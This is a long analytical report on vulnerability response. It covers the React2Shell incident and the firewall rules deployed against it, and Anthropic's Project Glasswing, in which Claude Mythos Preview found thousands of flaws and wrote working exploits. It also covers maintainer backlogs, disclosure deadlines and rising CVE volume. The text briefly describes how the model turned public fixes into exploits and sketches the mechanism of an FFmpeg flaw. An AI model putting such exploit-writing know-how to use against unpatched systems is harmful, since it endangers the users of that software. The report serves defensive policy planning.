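A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website and drops those that look like an attack. One new rule at a large hosting firm can protect many sites whose owners have not yet patched. Vercel, which maintains Next.js, contacted AWS, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and others before the flaw was public, so their defences were in place on 3 December. CERT-EU now recommends such shared services because they can deploy a rule in hours, while patches take weeks.

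Such rules work by matching patterns, and attackers can disguise their requests to avoid a match. Vercel offered $50,000 for each new way around its firewall. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* reports that 116 researchers sent 156 submissions, which yielded 20 distinct techniques and cost the company $1 million. Staff read about eight submissions for each technique and used AI models to help reproduce them. They updated the firewall 20 times in the first 48 hours. Vercel and other hosts also changed the software that runs customers' code so that the attack would fail even if a request got through.

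The rush to defend against React2Shell also caused an outage. On 5 December, Cloudflare engineers were increasing how much of each request the company's firewall reads, and they switched off an internal testing tool that could not handle the change. Switching it off triggered an old programming error, and for about 25 minutes websites carrying roughly 28% of the company's web traffic returned errors (Cloudflare, 2025). Administrators who turn off a server to protect it also disrupt service, but only for their own users.

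In CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*, Talha Tariq, Vercel's chief technology officer, said his team worked around the clock for at least two weeks. He had coordinated the industry largely through people he knew personally at the big firms, and he wanted a more durable arrangement. A national coordinator could, with little effort, keep a tested list of such contacts for software makers who have none of their own at firms like Google.

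### Exploits that did not work

Public exploit code usually helps administrators test their servers as well as helping attackers, but much of the code published after React2Shell was useless. The security firm VulnCheck, which reviews exploits by hand, had accepted 128 from GitHub and rejected 127 by noon on 10 December. In *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, Baines describes the first wave as almost entirely AI-generated and worthless until a real exploit appeared on 4 December. Trend Micro also found nearly 145 exploits of varying quality.

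Many of the fake exploits worked only if a developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors. An administrator who ran one against a vulnerable site would see it fail, and might wrongly conclude that the site was safe and delay patching. Davidson published a warning about this around half a day after disclosure, but some publications and vulnerability databases had already linked to fakes.

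Scanners also flagged sites whose hosts had already blocked the attack. Davidson suspected that researchers were sending many false reports to companies' bounty programmes based on these results, and someone has to read and close each report. VulnCheck's experience suggests that a single team should sort the exploit code and publish the results for every response body to use. At half an hour for each of VulnCheck's 255 exploits, the review would take one person about 128 hours, or roughly three weeks.

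Darktrace, another security company, later found an attacker using a React2Shell exploit kit written with AI that worked, according to TechNadu's *AI-Generated Malware Exploits React2Shell Vulnerability as LLM-Assisted Cyberattacks Target Cloud Infrastructure*.

### What the response bodies did in December

CISA listed React2Shell about two days after its disclosure and gave agencies three weeks to patch. Partway through, it cut that period to one week. The Record's *Federal agencies now only have one more day to patch React2Shell bug* reported the change one day before the new deadline. ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (2025) gave Thai readers the new date and attributed the change to the rapid rise in attacks. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-041* (2025) listed the affected frameworks and told EU institutions to update as soon as possible.

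CISA also asked agencies, after applying the fix, to check every internet-facing React server for signs of a break-in. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, reproduces this note from the catalogue entry. CISA made such checks part of a standing rule in 2026 with Binding Operational Directive 26-04.

A Japanese case shows why the check mattered. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) reconstructs the attacks on one web server whose owner it does not name. The first intruder installed cryptomining software at 15:52 Japanese time on 5 December, about nine hours after Rapid7 had confirmed a public exploit and eight hours before CISA listed the flaw. Over the next two days other intruders added more miners and several backdoors, programs that let them return later. On the evening of 7 December somebody replaced the website with a message in four languages urging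 the owner to patch. The owner learned of the intrusions only when a user of the site reported the message, 54 hours after the first break-in.

JPCERT/CC's analysts found suspicious requests from more than 100 internet addresses. The server's logs did not record the contents of the requests, so the analysts had to judge them by their size and form. They could not identify one file because it had been deleted. Removing the cryptominer and patching the server would have left the backdoors running.

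### Which task held up the response

In both cases, skilled researchers reported one or two flaws and the software's makers confirmed them without trouble, so receiving reports was not the problem. Microsoft took roughly two months to release a patch, and the React team took four days.

With SharePoint, the first delay was in installing patches. After 18 July, the harder job was finding and removing intruders whom faster patching could no longer keep out. A response body in this situation needs people who can investigate servers, or a list of private firms that can. It also needs a quick way to receive tips from researchers such as Eye Security, who will often know about victims first.

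With React2Shell, installing the patch remained the main delay for the first week, and a national deadline could do little about the earliest attacks. If CISA had imposed the three-day limit it adopted in 2026, counted from the day it listed the vulnerability, agencies would have had until 8 December. By then several intruders had been inside the Japanese server for days. A shorter deadline is still worth having because it protects the many servers that attackers have not yet reached, but only the hosting firms' rules were in place before the first attack.

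That protection depended on many websites sitting behind a few large firms. SharePoint servers on an organisation's own premises had no such common defence, and CISA had to tell owners to disconnect them from the internet if they could not switch on the recommended malware scanning. Early warning also tells more people about a secret flaw. The React team limited this risk by allowing two days between bringing in the hosting firms and going public, much less than coordinators usually plan for.

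The hosting firms also had about 30 hours between disclosure and the first working public exploit, partly because the AI-written exploits of December 2025 were so poor. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could write working exploits. For a flaw like React2Shell, response bodies should assume that attackers will have working code on the day of disclosure, so the blocking rules have to be ready before the advisory goes out.

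## Project Glasswing: thousands of AI-found flaws and the people who must fix them

Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because it could write working exploits. On 7 April 2026, through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic also ran its models over open-source software, and by November it had a list of nearly 38,000 possible flaws. As far as Anthropic knew, the projects' maintainers, who are often unpaid, had fixed 629 of them.

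### Who received the model

Eleven partners joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access. Anthropic argued in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that other developers would soon have similar models and might be less careful about who used them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that they worried less about the model's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to combine several into a complete attack.

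Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. The credits were therefore worth up to 25 times the funding for the people who would receive many of the model's reports. This ratio slightly overstates the gap, since partners could also use the credits to write patches.

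Anthropic loosened the restriction in October 2026, when it opened its strongest models to security professionals who pass a vetting programme with three tiers of access. It moved the Glasswing members into one of those tiers.

### How Anthropic tested it

In the Firefox test, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already repaired them. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 wrote two, but these totals count successful attempts, and one flaw can account for many of them. The test program also lacked Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code even after an attacker has taken control of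 it, so an attack on a real user would have needed at least one more flaw. In a separate case, Mythos Preview did get past such barriers by chaining four flaws in a web browser.

A second test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random input to make them crash. Each model got one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and the team graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next). Two older models, Opus 4.6 and a smaller one, each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3, and neither reached level 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the lowest levels and reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

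To search for unknown flaws, the team put a project's source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain a vulnerability, and separate copies then worked through different files. A final copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

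The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table showing which slice each block of the picture belongs to, with the number 65,535 meaning that a block belongs to no slice. An attacker can build a frame with so many slices that one of them has that number. The program then mistakes an empty position for part of the picture and writes outside its memory. Years of automated testing had missed the flaw. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a working exploit from it, but someone still had to read the report and write a fix.

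The most worrying result for response bodies is that the model can write exploits for flaws that are already public. Given only a CVE identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed the flaw, it wrote working Linux kernel exploits without human help. One multi-step exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning.

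### Planted flaws and real ones

Other AI systems had found flaws before Mythos Preview did. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the teams' automated systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The organisers can count missed flaws only among those they planted, because nobody knows how many others remain in real software.

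An AI system built by AISLE, a security start-up, found all 12 of the flaws fixed in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web. The maintainers rated most of them low severity, but OpenSSL is among the most closely inspected programs in the world. The release came three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

In June, the research group Epoch AI weighed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combining about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had put the two level, partly because testers had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

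The gain in finding flaws was much less clear, because models already scored close to the maximum on every good test of it. Epoch AI looked instead at the number of serious flaws published by 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. That rise may only reflect more money spent on searching, since Glasswing brought up to $100 million in credits. AISLE also claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had shown off, but recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole project. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

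Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was probably fewer false reports and better judgement of severity. Both would greatly help the people who read the reports. The disclosure figures provide a partial check on this conclusion.

### From candidate to patch

A finding starts as a candidate that a model puts on Anthropic's list. One of six outside security firms then reproduces it, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes because they asked to receive every finding. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts the findings at each step. The May figures below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

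| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by the project | 97 | 629 |

By November the firms had reviewed about one candidate in six, and Anthropic says this human review sets the pace. Only 1,862 of the reported flaws had been reviewed. The other 3,225 were reported without review, so some may be false. Anthropic also admits that it has lacked the capacity to report many confirmed flaws, so part of the gap arises before any volunteer maintainer is involved.

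In the 23 weeks between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if no more were reported. The rate should improve, because many of the reports are recent and patches take time. But the share of reported flaws with a patch has risen only from 6% to 12%.

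### The dispute over how many flaws are fixed

VulnCheck, the firm that sorted the React2Shell exploits, has followed the project since its launch. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by researcher Patrick Garrity, uses the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. Each entry begins as a hash, a fingerprint computed from the details of a flaw, which keeps the flaw secret but lets anyone check later that Anthropic has not changed the details. This partly answers Schneier's complaint that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

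Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, sets out Garrity's count of the 7,349 entries:

- 217 fixed
- 4,866 reported to maintainers
- 193 not yet reported
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn

Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws and marked only 15 more as fixed, which Garrity called a "staggering failure".

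The figure of 217 patched flaws is too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German analysis, checked it against Anthropic's dashboard, which listed 629. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. About 400 of the flaws that VulnCheck lists as only reported therefore probably have a patch. Garrity also found 442 CVE identifiers credited to Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low because projects usually publish an identifier when the fix is ready. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products. Even so, seven of every eight reported flaws had no known patch.

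Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's questions when Poireault's article appeared. It does explain on its dashboard one number that Garrity distrusts, the 94.2% of findings that proved real. The percentage covers only the findings that the outside firms reviewed. It includes flaws that somebody had already reported, and flaws that the maintainer will probably never fix because they fall outside what the project tries to protect against. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how many reports were worth a maintainer's time.

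In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, outside firms and Anthropic had reviewed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and they upheld that rating for 1,094, or 62%. VulnCheck cites a later analysis, repeated by Cornelißen, in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The samples differ, so part of the fall in agreement may come from the mix of flaws. But people who know a project seem to rate its flaws lower than paid reviewers do, so a coordinator who sorts cases by the reporter's rating will give too many of them top priority.

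Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws. Carlini and colleagues had expected break-ins to rise as much as discoveries, and had warned that most incident teams could not hire enough people to keep up. By November, the flaws that Anthropic itself found had not led to such a rise in break-ins. The evidence is limited because nobody sees every attack and most of the reported flaws are still secret, but it suggests that the work of reading reports and writing fixes can grow very fast while the work of helping victims of those flaws barely changes.

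### Why a fix takes longer than a find

The maintainer first has to reproduce the failure on the right version. For memory errors, such as the one in FFmpeg, AddressSanitizer stops the program when the error occurs. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. No comparable tool exists for logic flaws, such as a rule that shows a file to the wrong user, so a person who knows what the program should do has to judge whether its behaviour is a flaw.

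Someone then has to write a patch that removes the cause of the flaw without breaking anything users depend on. A patch that blocks only the reported demonstration leaves the flaw open to a slightly different attack, as Microsoft found with SharePoint. Anthropic sends a proposed patch where it can, which saves the maintainer some writing, but the maintainer must still read it, test it and take responsibility for it. In May Anthropic acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

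The last step is to release the patch, which protects only those who install it. The project has to build and test a new version, decide whether to publish an advisory, and tell the companies that package the software for others. Several fixes can share one release, so this step takes less work per flaw than the others.

If these steps take 16 hours for a typical flaw, fixing the 4,458 unpatched flaws would take about 71,000 hours, or 40 people working for a year. That is an average of about 105 hours for each of the 680 projects. A volunteer who can give five hours a week would need 21 weeks, well beyond a 90-day deadline, and some projects received far more flaw reports than average. At $100 an hour, clearing the backlog would cost about $7 million, which is nearly twice what Anthropic donated but small beside the $100 million in credits. Money alone would not be enough, since few people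 know any one project well enough to repair it safely.

### curl and the Internet Bug Bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and servers, and a small team maintains it. During 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained repeatedly of AI-written reports describing flaws that did not exist. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive to send bad ones. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in shared internet software, held out until April, and by then good reports were arriving alongside the bad. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), maintainers have gone from mostly worthless AI reports to high-quality ones.

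curl's experience with Anthropic's models has been less happy. In May a Mythos Preview scan produced five findings labelled as confirmed, and after hours of checking, the team was left with one low-severity flaw. Several other AI tools had already been over the code, and Stenberg saw no sign that this one did better. A lack of flaws in a well-checked program is good news, so the scan is weak evidence against the model. The hours are the more useful figure. A maintainer can close a badly invented report in minutes, but has to work through a detailed and plausible one before finding out that it is wrong.

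Anthropic launched its OSS Scanner in October to get round its own shortage of reviewers. Projects that sign up receive the findings at once, with no human check. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with serious reports. Stenberg said on 6 November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published, the team judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be of low severity, and had yet to assess nine. Even if all nine are real, fewer than half of the 34 described a vulnerability. The rate for reviewed findings was 94.2%, which suggests that the outside firms filter out many false reports, although they and the curl team may also disagree about what counts as a flaw.

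Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many from so many sources. Public reporting spares maintainers private work, such as keeping a fix hidden and agreeing on a release date, and lets anyone help. Attackers can read the reports too, but that is a reasonable risk for minor flaws. The rule depends on reporters rating severity honestly, since an inflated rating sends a minor report into the private queue.

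### Companies that repair their own code

Organisations with paid engineers have fixed far more flaws. Anthropic's product page *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla's April release contained 271 fixes for flaws found by Mythos Preview, more than 20 times its usual monthly number. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), though that number probably includes many small faults that would never receive a CVE identifier.

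These companies control the code, employ people who know it and can decide what to postpone. An open-source project with two volunteers has none of these advantages. The Linux kernel falls in between, because many of its developers work on it for an employer. AI had found 948 flaws in the kernel by November, according to *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 量子位, but that count doesn't show how many have been fixed.

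Microsoft bundles its fixes, so administrators can install many of the 1,400 at once, and one update may close hundreds of flaws on a machine. But larger bundles take more testing and give attackers more clues when they compare the old code with the new. A response body cannot usefully write a warning about each fix, so its analysts have to pick out the few that matter from a number that has grown sharply.

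### Shorter deadlines and duplicate finds

Flaws are hard to keep secret when similar AI tools find the same ones. Garrity counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger on 8 September and 1,670 on 2 November. Some of the increase is probably delayed record-keeping, because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, but by November more than one entry in five was a duplicate. Someone had to search for each duplicate, and an attacker could have found the same flaw.

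Anthropic had trouble keeping to its old 90-day limit. In June Garrity counted ten undisclosed findings that had already passed it and 168 more that soon would. On 16 November Anthropic announced shorter limits in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It will publish high- and critical-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them and all others after 45, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. Maintainers with serious flaws already past the old deadline get 30 more days. Anthropic will still negotiate when a fix is hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure, and the limits do not apply to unchecked findings such as those from OSS Scanner. The 30-day limit is shorter than the 45 days that CERT/CC and CISA start from.

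If somebody else has a 2% chance of finding a given flaw in any week, the chance that they find it is about 23% over 90 days and about 8% over 30 days. The shorter limit clearly helps if the maintainer can fix the flaw within 30 days. If not, publication reveals a flaw that might otherwise have stayed secret. To finish in time, the volunteer at the average project in the estimate above would have to work about 25 hours a week. Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with maintainers before it sends many reports to one project, and the policy's success will depend heavily on whether it does.

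Keeping the details of a flaw secret after a patch is also much less useful than it was. Anthropic will now wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, down from 45. The wait gives users time to update, but Mythos Preview needed only a vulnerability's identifier and the changed code to write an exploit, so anyone with a comparable model can start writing one on the day the patch is released.

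One policy change directly affects response bodies such as CERT/CC and CISA, which act as outside coordinators. If a maintainer does not reply, Anthropic will aim to pass the case to a coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. As of 2 November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's reports. If a coordinator took all of them and each needed ten hours to find a contact, check for duplicates and agree on a date, the work would fill about eight full-time posts for a year. Some of those reports were only days old, and others will have gone to projects that nobody maintains any more, where a coordinator can do little except warn users. Other companies are also sending reports, so eight posts would not cover all the work.

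## The CVE list and the National Vulnerability Database under rising volume

A patch helps only the people who know they need it, and most of them find out through two public catalogues that the US government funds. The CVE list gives each disclosed flaw a number, and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds the details that software needs to use the record. The CVE list grew by more than 100,000 flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The NVD had already fallen behind at a far lower volume.

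### How a record is made and enriched

Whoever assigns the CVE number, usually the software's maker, also writes the first version of the record. The NVD's system copies each new record within about an hour, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Analysts then enrich it in four ways:

- They score the flaw's severity.
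- They classify the kind of programming mistake behind it.
- They list the affected products and versions in a standard format.
- They add links to public sources.

Scoring and product naming take about 80% of the analysts' time, and naming takes most of that. Names follow the Common Platform Enumeration format, which gives each version of a product a fixed name that a computer can match. If a product is new, an analyst first has to add it to NIST's dictionary. Some makers supply the names themselves, but even large companies get the format wrong, and the analysts have to redo the entry. Outsiders can propose dictionary entries only by email, and analysts process each one by hand.

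Scanners and patching tools depend on these names. A scanner lists the software on a machine and looks for the same names in the database. If nobody has yet added a name for the file-sharing program with the faulty login page, the scanner finds no match, and its report looks the same as for a safe machine. The administrator then has to read the original record or buy the data from a private supplier. According to NIST, about 300,000 users downloaded an average of 22 terabytes a day from the NVD in the 30 days before 7 April 2026.

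NIST, part of the Commerce Department, hires contractors to enrich CVE records for the NVD. CISA pays MITRE to run the CVE programme. It also used to help fund the NVD, and provided nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about half of the NVD's funding. No law sets out what the NVD must produce or how fast.

### Two earlier failures

The NVD's backlog began when its enrichment contract lapsed in February 2024 and enrichment almost stopped. A larger company had bought the contractor in January 2021, making it ineligible to renew a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 but did not have a replacement in place in time. CISA did not renew its funding for the NVD in 2024. The NIST division chief in charge was unwilling to ask for more money, citing other priorities, and more than a month passed before NIST's leaders reallocated funds.

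NIST awarded a new contract in May 2024 and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The backlog was about 13,000 flaws, and the Inspector General calculated that NIST would have had to process 6,200 a month to keep its promise. It has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. A fully trained team doing nothing else could have processed about 5,300, and the new analysts were not fully trained until November. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

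The delays also affected the most urgent flaws. The Inspector General checked 226 flaws that CISA had listed as exploited and found that NIST took more than one weekday to enrich 34% of them. The Inspector General chose that limit because NIST had not set one.

CISA started its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024, which filled part of the gap. CISA and NIST did not coordinate, although they used the same contractor. By the end of 2025 they had repeated each other's work at least 21,000 times, which cost NIST about $200,000. CISA stopped naming affected products in December 2024, partly because the task took so long, and NIST is now the only government source for that information.

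The CVE list nearly stopped in April 2025, when MITRE's contract with CISA was about to run out. A memo warning that the funding would end became public, and CISA extended the contract at the last minute. Gibson told Infosecurity Magazine that the scare prompted several rival initiatives, which began to fragment the system. CISA staff have since assured him that the programme is well funded. He would still like other funders to join, so that assigning CVE numbers to flaws does not depend on one agency's budget.

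Both failures came from a contract with a known end date and had nothing to do with AI. The NVD's new team needed about six months to become fully trained, so a response body that starts hiring when a surge arrives will probably get little use from the new staff for the first half a year.

### From 48,000 flaws to more than 100,000

The number of new CVE records has grown more in 2026 than forecasters expected. In February FIRST, the association that Gibson heads, published a median forecast of 59,427 new records for the year, with a 90% chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). In June FIRST raised its estimate to about 66,000. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), which summarizes that update, reports that volume is running more than 46% above the original forecast.

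The 46% figure is misleading because it comes from comparing the first four months with a path that led to 43,757 flaws for the year, well below the median that FIRST had published. Gamblin, one of FIRST's forecasters, made this comparison in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026). Measured against the published median, the revision was only about 10%.

The revised forecast was also soon out of date. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that the list had passed 67,000 new flaws by mid-September. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

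By these counts, new flaws have averaged about 17,000 a month since mid-September. If that pace holds, the year's total will be around 125,000, above the top of FIRST's range.

It is also more than three times the 5,300 a month that the Inspector General thought the NVD's team could handle at best. If CISA's $3.8 million was half the budget, the NVD cost about $7.6 million in 2023. Enriching every flaw at the autumn pace would cost about $25 million a year if costs rise in proportion to volume. The government could find that money more easily than it could hire and train three times as many analysts.

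### How much of the rise comes from AI

AI had little to do with the growth early in the year. GitHub, the code-hosting site, published 4,313 CVE records from January to April, compared with 785 in the same months of 2025. Gamblin found that this increase accounted for more than half of the list's growth. GitHub had enlarged its team and was giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already announced under its own numbering. VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws no other authority has claimed, went from 26 records to 837. Software had not become less safe in those months, and flaws credited to AI made up less than 1% of the total.

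AI's share has clearly grown since then, but nobody has measured it well. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing", according to KIberblick. The share directly credited to AI is much smaller. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 1,061 flaws credited to AI by the middle of the year, equal to about 3% of those published in the first half. The 442 flaws that VulnCheck had traced to Anthropic by 9 November were about 0.5% of the year's total.

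Credits give only a minimum count of flaws found with AI, because a CVE record does not have to name the tool that found the flaw. Microsoft's figures suggest how many flaws the credits miss. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the company's monthly releases averaged about 100 flaws before June and contained 1,415 in October, a volume Microsoft credits to language models. The whole CVE list grew by about 4,000 a month in 2025 and about 17,000 a month this autumn, so Microsoft's extra 1,300 made up roughly a tenth of the rise. A contribution that large from one company makes Bressers's "majority" plausible for the autumn, though it is a judgement rather than a count.

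Staffing plans depend on whether the rise is permanent. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, expects it to level off once AI has searched the existing stock of old code. GitHub will also eventually finish renumbering old advisories. Both arguments favour automation and temporary contracts over a large permanent staff. But newer models may find flaws in code that older models have already searched, and programmers keep writing more code, so a response body should not plan on volume falling back to the 2025 level.

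### Do attacked flaws rise with the total?

VulnCheck reports that attackers use about 1.4% of flaws and that this share has stayed stable. If the share holds, doubling the number of published flaws would double the number attacked, so its stability is less reassuring than some commentators suggest. At 1.4%, 100,000 published flaws would mean 1,400 attacked ones. VulnCheck's catalogue of attacked flaws gained 1,363 entries in 2026 by mid-November. It gained 884 in all of 2025, according to VulnCheck (2026). At this year's average pace, the 2026 total would reach about 1,570, a rise of 77%.

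Most of the increase came after June. Garrity counted 495 attacked flaws in the first half of the year, and the second column below is the November total minus those 495. The number of flaws published in the first half is estimated from that count and the 1.4% share.

| | January to June | 1 July to 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | about 35,000 | about 65,000 |
| Attacked flaws added | 495 | 868 |
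| Attacked share | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Attacked flaws added per week | 19 | 45 |

The share barely changed, while the number of attacked flaws per week more than doubled. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, since VulnCheck runs decoy servers and actively searches for new attacks. Additions to CISA's catalogue have grown more slowly. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 by 27 November, against 224 in 2025, a rise of 45%. Both lists are adding attacked flaws faster than before, but additions to CISA's are rising more slowly than the number of published flaws.

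By Garrity's figures, the share of flaws that are attacked fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, because publications grew much faster than attacks. The two counts also cover different periods. The attacked flaws that VulnCheck adds in a given month include many published in earlier years, while the total counts only new records. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacked flaws, does not divide one count by the other, on the grounds that publications grew partly because more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which has no effect on attacks. When GitHub gives numbers to a thousand old advisories, the attacked share falls without making anyone safer. For planning, a response body should follow the number of attacked flaws rather than the share.

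That number will probably keep rising for some months. In the first half of 2026, the median attacked flaw reached VulnCheck's catalogue 80 days after publication, down from 120 days in 2025. About two-fifths of this year's flaws came out after August, so many had been public for less than 80 days in mid-November.

Attackers also seem to exploit flaws that AI finds. Of the 1,061 that Garrity identified, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, but these figures make it hard to argue that AI finds only flaws that attackers ignore. The rate was lower for flaws that Anthropic found, at two in 442.

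### FIRST's view of the patching work

FIRST argued in June that more published flaws do not necessarily mean more work for the organisations that run the software. It found that although total disclosures had grown, the number of flaws that matter had hardly risen. It also observed that software makers were fixing more flaws in each release but not releasing more often. It concluded that the daily work of patching might therefore stay about the same in the near term, while the makers' own work grew.

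Data from the first half of the year support FIRST's argument. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). The point about releases still looks right in the autumn. Microsoft's October release fixed more than ten times the usual number of flaws, but an administrator could install it in one monthly round, and attackers had already exploited only one of the flaws.

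FIRST's claim that the number of dangerous flaws was steady has not held up through the autumn. Each attacked flaw can force an organisation to patch outside its monthly round and to check whether an intruder got in first. A department that runs one in 20 of the products on VulnCheck's list would have had about 44 such flaws in 2025. If each took 40 hours to find, patch and check, that would be one person's work for a year. At the 2026 pace it would have 78, or nearly two people's work. A large department could manage the increase if the flaws did not arrive together, but a small organisation with one administrator would have much more trouble.

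The extra work on exploited flaws is also modest for the response body. If an analyst needs two hours to check the evidence behind each new entry in VulnCheck's catalogue, fewer than three people could handle the autumn's rate of 45 entries a week. Enriching every published flaw would take more than three times the NVD's whole team.

CISA might do well to hire those three people. In the first half of the year, attackers tried 61 of the newly attacked flaws on VulnCheck's decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes a more recent gap. OpenEMR is free software for patient records that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. More than 100 of its flaws received CVE numbers in November, many from VulnCheck, and attackers began using five of them within 24 hours. VulnCheck's decoys recorded over 1,000 attacks on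 eight OpenEMR flaws in 23 days. None of the eight was in CISA's catalogue on 4 December, so a clinic that patched only what CISA listed would have missed them.

### What NIST and CISA have changed

On 15 April 2026, NIST announced that it would stop trying to enrich every flaw and would enrich only those that meet new criteria. It would also stop giving every flaw its own severity score. The Inspector General had recommended cutting back on scoring because nearly 80% of the organisations that submit records already supplied scores by August 2025. The Inspector General estimated that the cutback would free about $800,000 over two years.

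The Inspector General also doubted that a second score adds much. Three of the office's specialists scored 69 flaws, with two people working separately on each, and the pairs gave identical answers for only eight. This is a strict test, since two people can differ on one component and still reach similar scores. NIST replied that its analysts train for months and that it double-checks their work. It also warned that makers may be biased when scoring flaws in their own products, but gave the Inspector General no evidence of this.

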